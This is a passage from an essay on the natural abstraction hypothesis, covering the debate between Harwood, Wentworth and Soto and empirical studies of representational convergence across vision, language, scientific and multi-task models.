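The objection is less of a problem for retargeting the search, which needs the AI's concept of whatever people want it to aim at. That concept is more likely to be a shared one. The commenter anticipated this response and argued that researchers would first have to identify the original goal to know what to overwrite. That may not be necessary, since a driver can change the destination in a car's navigation system without recognising the old address. But the driver can do this because the system has a clearly marked place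 for the destination and nothing else depends on it, which might not be true of a trained network.

### Two goals on one board

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, rejects convergence more directly. He argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike, not because of anything about the world. His main example is a thought experiment with a board of six by six pixels, each black or white. A program sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the program gets a score and the board resets to a random pattern.

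System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B gets a point for every black pixel in the inner four-by-four square and every white pixel in the outer rim. The systems are otherwise identical, and both must use short programs, so neither can store a separate instruction for each pixel. Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to develop "middle square" and "outer rim", with neither developing the other's concepts.

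These concepts are unrelated, because knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is in the middle square or the rim. The top half contains 8 of the 16 pixels in the middle square and 10 of the 20 in the rim, which is half of each.

Wentworth replied in the comments that systems don't need similar goals or sensors to converge on the same concepts, as long as their goals and environment reward "fairly general-purpose capabilities" and they attain those capabilities. The more their sensors differ, the more capability they need. People can't see ultraviolet or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Weaker or narrower agents use subsets of the same discrete set of abstractions, and those with similar goals tend to use similar subsets.

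A and B are narrow agents, since each plays one fixed game. We can make the game reward generality by announcing the scoring rule only halfway through. A program that has to be ready for either rule would benefit from representing each pixel by its row and column, which it needs anyway to move the cursor. It could then construct "top half" or "middle square" as required. Two such programs would share the concepts of row and column even if they got different rules. But this works only because both rules are simple in terms of rows and columns. There are 2³⁶ ways, about 69 billion, to choose a target colour for every pixel, and for almost all of them a program could do little better than store a list of the colours. Wentworth's reply therefore depends on the goals that agents might face having some structure in common.

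Another commenter defended the hypothesis by arguing that the halves and the square are features of the scoring rules, not of the board, and so were never natural abstractions of the board. But if both systems play on the same board, each has to predict the other's moves and so has a reason to learn the other's concepts. Similarly, the category of kosher animals matters to an outsider mainly because it matters to other people.

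Harwood then asked whether it is impossible to model the world without natural abstractions, or just not useful. Wentworth said it was possible. A system could simulate everything at the quantum level, which would give correct answers but take exponentially more computing. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, which may take little computing but gives wrong answers. Reasoning that is correct and takes little computing, he wrote, "routes through natural abstractions".

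Harwood was frustrated that defenders of the hypothesis agreed with him when he pointed to systems with different concepts, but didn't count this as evidence against it. Wentworth, however, called a failure to converge across different goals and constraints "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided the systems have general-purpose capabilities. He also predicted that even weak agents would not use a continuum of abstractions.

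The first test is informative only if researchers measure generality without referring to concepts. Wentworth wrote that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If that were the definition, no observation could count against this part of the hypothesis, because an agent unable to use those abstractions wouldn't qualify as fully general. Richens and colleagues use a better measure, which is success across a wide range of goals.

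### Useful for what?

Wentworth's reply relies on some concepts being useful for many different goals. Soto's circularity argument in *Why does generalization work?* casts doubt on whether such usefulness can single out any concept. According to the argument, pressure is useful only to an observer who already cares about something it affects, and just as many variables depend on any other partition.

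A simple case shows why he is right about the counting. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, so that each microstate leads to exactly one later microstate and no two lead to the same one. Then knowing whether the pressure is high or low now answers exactly one yes-or-no question about the later microstate, and knowing whether the number of particles in the left half of the container is odd or even now also answers exactly one. By this count, the two partitions are equally useful.

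The two questions are very different, though. In a sealed, isolated container at equilibrium, knowing the pressure now settles whether it will be high or low later, which is almost the same question. Before long, the question that the odd-or-even rule settles is about an intricate combination of every particle's position and velocity, which no realistic observer could measure or use. Pressure stands out because it persists, and it does so regardless of what anyone cares about.

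The reader who thought that almost any mind would arrive at the concept of pressure described this as the territory constraining the map, and contrasted pressure with the "center point of America", the point with half the population on either side. Anyone can define such a point, but very little else depends on it. Soto answered that a territory could still lead to two very different kinds of map that don't correspond to each other, and that we can only tell whether ours does by looking at its details. Both sets of macrostates in his toy model would persist, so persistence doesn't rule this out.

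In a footnote to the dialogue, Soto considered removing the observer from the definition by averaging. A natural abstraction would then be a property that is, on average, a good summary for most observers and goals. He expected that deciding how to take the average would be tricky, and thought the definition would be of little use if observers' concepts differed widely. He concluded that the important question is how much their concepts converge.

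## How much convergence has been measured

Researchers can train AI systems that differ in what they sense or what they learn to do, and then measure how similar the systems' internal workings are. Nobody can compute the average over observers and goals that Soto considered, because there is no list of possible observers.

At each layer, a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers called a representation. Each network encodes inputs differently, so researchers compare which inputs have similar representations in each network. One common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Suppose two networks process the same 1,024 items. For each item, we list the 10 others with the closest representations in each network and count how many appear on both lists. If three do, the item scores 0.3. The networks' score is the average over all items. Unrelated networks would score about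 10/1,024, or 0.01. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities and also runs from 0 to 1.

Both measures ignore rotations, so they can't test the discreteness claim. Suppose one network stores a gear's rotational velocity ω and temperature T as separate numbers, while another stores the mixtures (ω + T)/√2 and (ω − T)/√2. The distances between gears are the same in both networks, so they get a perfect score even though only the first stores the two quantities separately. A high score shows only that networks arrange similar information in a similar way.

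### Models with different senses

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared representation of reality as they grow, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main test compared vision models, which processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed the captions. In Soto's terms, these are observers with very different sensors. The more capable the language model, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

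Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more data. With the original 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but it means fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

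This happens because the test gets harder as the collection grows. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so it is the same in both models. In a large one, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10 items, the score stayed stable at every size. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

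Poor captions explain only part of the gap. The researchers tried descriptions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They also averaged each category's representations and compared how the two kinds of model arranged the categories. The correlation was 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

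These results damage the natural abstraction hypothesis less than the Platonic one. Wentworth expects minds to share good summaries but allows them to track different details. If both models have the category "car", it doesn't matter much that one sorts cars by pose and the other by make. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how fine the shared concepts should be, so it is hard to say what score would count against it.

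Wentworth also expects agreement to grow with capability, but the evidence for this is mixed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated with agreement with a vision model at 0.66 when the captions were detailed and written by people, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia data. The correlation was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to about a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

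With good captions, the best scores between vision and language models passed 0.3. That is higher than the scores for some systems trained to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 between models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, so their results concern the broad categories that Koepke and colleagues also found to be shared. The results don't show that better models converge on the details.

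There is also some evidence about how models use their representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a 2026 paper, assigns each word the direction inside a language model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Image classifiers have similar directions for their categories. A single rotation approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including directions for words not used to find the rotation. Rotating a word direction from a text-only model and adding it to a vision–language model's representation of one image region changed which object the model named there. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because the added direction had the expected effect. But vision–language models also learn from text, so the two models in that experiment did not learn from entirely different kinds of data.

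Photographs and captions both show the world at a human scale. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials and proteins. Some take in a molecule as a string of characters, others as the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, these two kinds of model had more similar representations than the vision and language models in Huh's work. The molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string contained most of the relevant information about the shape. That makes the similarity less surprising, since the type of input matters less when both types carry the same information.

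Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately also agreed more with the best model. But on familiar inputs, models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed badly and represented almost the same incomplete information. Observers can evidently agree because they are missing the same things, so agreement alone doesn't show that they have found the structure of the world.

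### Models with different goals

To isolate the effect of goals, researchers have to keep the data fixed and change only what the network learns to do. Xie, Huang and colleagues did this in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024), using computer-generated images that each showed one object in a random position and pose. They trained networks of the same design to report different properties of the object: its distance, position, rotation or category.

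The networks stayed very similar by CKA until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, networks with different goals often differed no more than networks with the same goal and different random starting points. To find out why, the researchers varied the images. When they increased the variety of objects, networks trained only to judge distance, position or rotation represented the object's category better in their middle layers. The networks seem to have learned about whatever varied in their data.

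This fits the earlier point that, when observations are fixed, a goal can only shorten the summary. For example, networks trained on categories represented an object's position in their middle layers and discarded much of that information in the last two. It also suggests that someone looking for an AI's concepts in its middle layers might find much the same ones whatever its goal, while the layers closest to its output could vary a lot with the goal.

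*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training objective is a central factor in whether the similarity between two models' representations holds across datasets, and that architecture and size appear to matter less. Two models trained with different objectives might therefore have similar representations on one set of images and less similar ones on another, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly from a single set.

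Wentworth's reply to Soto was about generality, so the most relevant experiment varies the number of goals. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a small world from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks were geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. Networks saw only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, never the coordinates.

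Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like structures, while the angle task produced something closer to a flat surface. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The single-task networks also reached high accuracy, so weak performance doesn't explain why they differed.

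This is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that a wider range of goals makes observers converge, and also for Soto's claim that narrow goals can make them diverge. But all the networks had the same architecture. All seven tasks also depend on the same two coordinates, so the tasks shared structure from the start. As with the game of black and white pixels, convergence may depend on how much structure the goals share.

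Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic to test whether a network trained on all seven tasks could take in new places. The network could use these cities in the other tasks to a significant degree if it learned about them through the angle task, but only for distances if it learned about them through the distance task. So even a network with a good general map may fail to fit new places into it. These are small networks that learn by further training, and a system that reasons about new information might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with the right concepts can easily extend them.

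*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about agents that act. The agents learn how valuable each action is for each of several goals, without an explicit model of the environment. The researchers then look for predictions about the environment that would make those values consistent.

One goal is often not enough. In a maze, an agent with a single goal may know only how far each square is from the exit. If two squares are equally far from it, the agent's values can't be used to tell which one a move leads to. Adding a second goal elsewhere can distinguish them, much as distances to several landmarks fix a position on a map. When outcomes are partly random, the guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states, though in practice far fewer often worked.

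In a simulation of a robot arm, four goals about position were enough to recover an accurate model. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agent had never trained to do. In a simulation of a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, agents trained on position and agents trained on velocity encoded nearly identical models.

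That is a striking degree of independence from goals. But as in Richens and colleagues' theorem, the researchers supply the description of the states, so the result doesn't show that the agents divide up the world in the same way.

Soto also allowed that an agent's route might leave some mark on its concepts. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) measures this in 20 pairs of networks with different training histories. After 10,000 further updates of shared training, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy. The effect on behaviour was small, as Soto expected, with paired networks giving different answers on 2.7% of examples. But their representations still showed a clear trace of their histories.

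### Comparisons with people

Agreement between AI systems helps alignment only if it extends to human concepts. Xie and colleagues scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their networks' representations predicted recorded responses in the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. A network trained only to judge distance scored 0.399, almost as high as one trained on 117 object categories, which scored 0.412.

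The networks were less alike in behaviour. Those trained on spatial tasks were worse at matching how primates categorise objects than those trained on categories. The behavioural test was about categories, so it favoured the second group, but one would expect goals to matter in this way. Networks can share much of their visual processing with a brain and still differ in the distinctions they act on.

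*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared the agreement between vision and language models with human judgments. When people chose which of several images best fitted a caption, the vision model's representation of their preferred image was also closer to the language model's representation of the caption. The agreement between the two kinds of model therefore follows some fairly subtle human preferences. This provides little evidence about abstract concepts such as liberty or a user's intention, which would matter more for alignment.

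In the paper that contains their translation theorem, Wentworth and Lorell see "ample empirical evidence of a high degree of convergence". They cite people's ability to learn words from a few examples, human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and the work of Huh and colleagues. They wrote this in September 2025, before Koepke and colleagues showed how much the agreement between vision and language models depends on the coarseness of the test.

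### Similar observers or a shared world

The biggest problem in interpreting these results is that the observers are so similar. People choose what to photograph, and they write the text that language models learn from. Cameras record roughly the range of light that human eyes can see. If a vision model and a language model both have the concept of a car, that may be because people photograph cars and write about them.

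Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that current models are converging on the human-scale world as people record it, not on the structure of reality itself. A model trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe might form concepts with no counterpart in ordinary photographs. Combining all existing datasets wouldn't settle the matter, because people designed the instruments that collected them. This is close to Soto's point about sensors. The models start with much the same S, so their similar summaries are unsurprising.

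Similar designs could also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA between language models of 0.864 before training and 0.612 afterwards. The paper's interpretation is that training makes the models less similar, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data.

The first number shows that a high score can mean very little, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An untrained network roughly scrambles its input, and two such scramblings can preserve many of the same similarities between inputs. Training replaces these similarities with learned ones, so the 0.612 could reflect new agreement about the world even though it is lower than the untrained score. To find out, researchers would need to compare which similarities the models share before and after training, as well as the scores.

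Shared data and architecture don't guarantee agreement either. In their review of earlier work, Chan and colleagues describe networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Different networks learned different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. The review also mentions that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself rather than from records of human games, developed some human chess concepts. But AlphaZero and human players share the rules of chess and the aim of winning, so this is stronger evidence of convergence across different sources of experience than across different goals.

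One commenter offered experimental results against the view that shared data explains everything. The commenter had trained models to learn which things tend to occur close together in time. Shuffling the order removed 95% of the signal, so the models had learned something about sequence and not just overall frequencies. The method worked on text and gene expression. On one test, it scored 0.902, while a simpler measure of similarity scored 0.534 and guessing would be expected to score 0.5.

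These results show that one learning method can find real structure in two very different domains, but not that models trained separately on those domains share any concepts. The same commenter also found that convergence isn't automatic. With a small body of text, the model memorised its examples, reached 97% accuracy in training and transferred nothing to new material. When the body of text was too large to memorise, the model reached only about 43% accuracy in training but learned concepts that applied to novels it had never processed. That supports Wentworth's view that limited capacity pushes minds towards good summaries, but it doesn't show whether different minds find the same ones.

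A better test would vary the data, the architecture and the goals together, and include observers whose data was not selected for human purposes. The scientific models come closest, but much of their data comes from simulations that use similar approximations to quantum mechanics, and the models still grouped by training dataset.

In a comment on the translation theorem, Wentworth wrote that anyone trying to apply this work directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. Someone can accept this and still cite neural networks as evidence, since networks can converge for reasons the theorem doesn't capture. The similarity scores don't test the theorem either, because a vision model that processes only photographs and a language model that processes only captions share no observed variables. The scores can still support or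 weaken the broader hypothesis.
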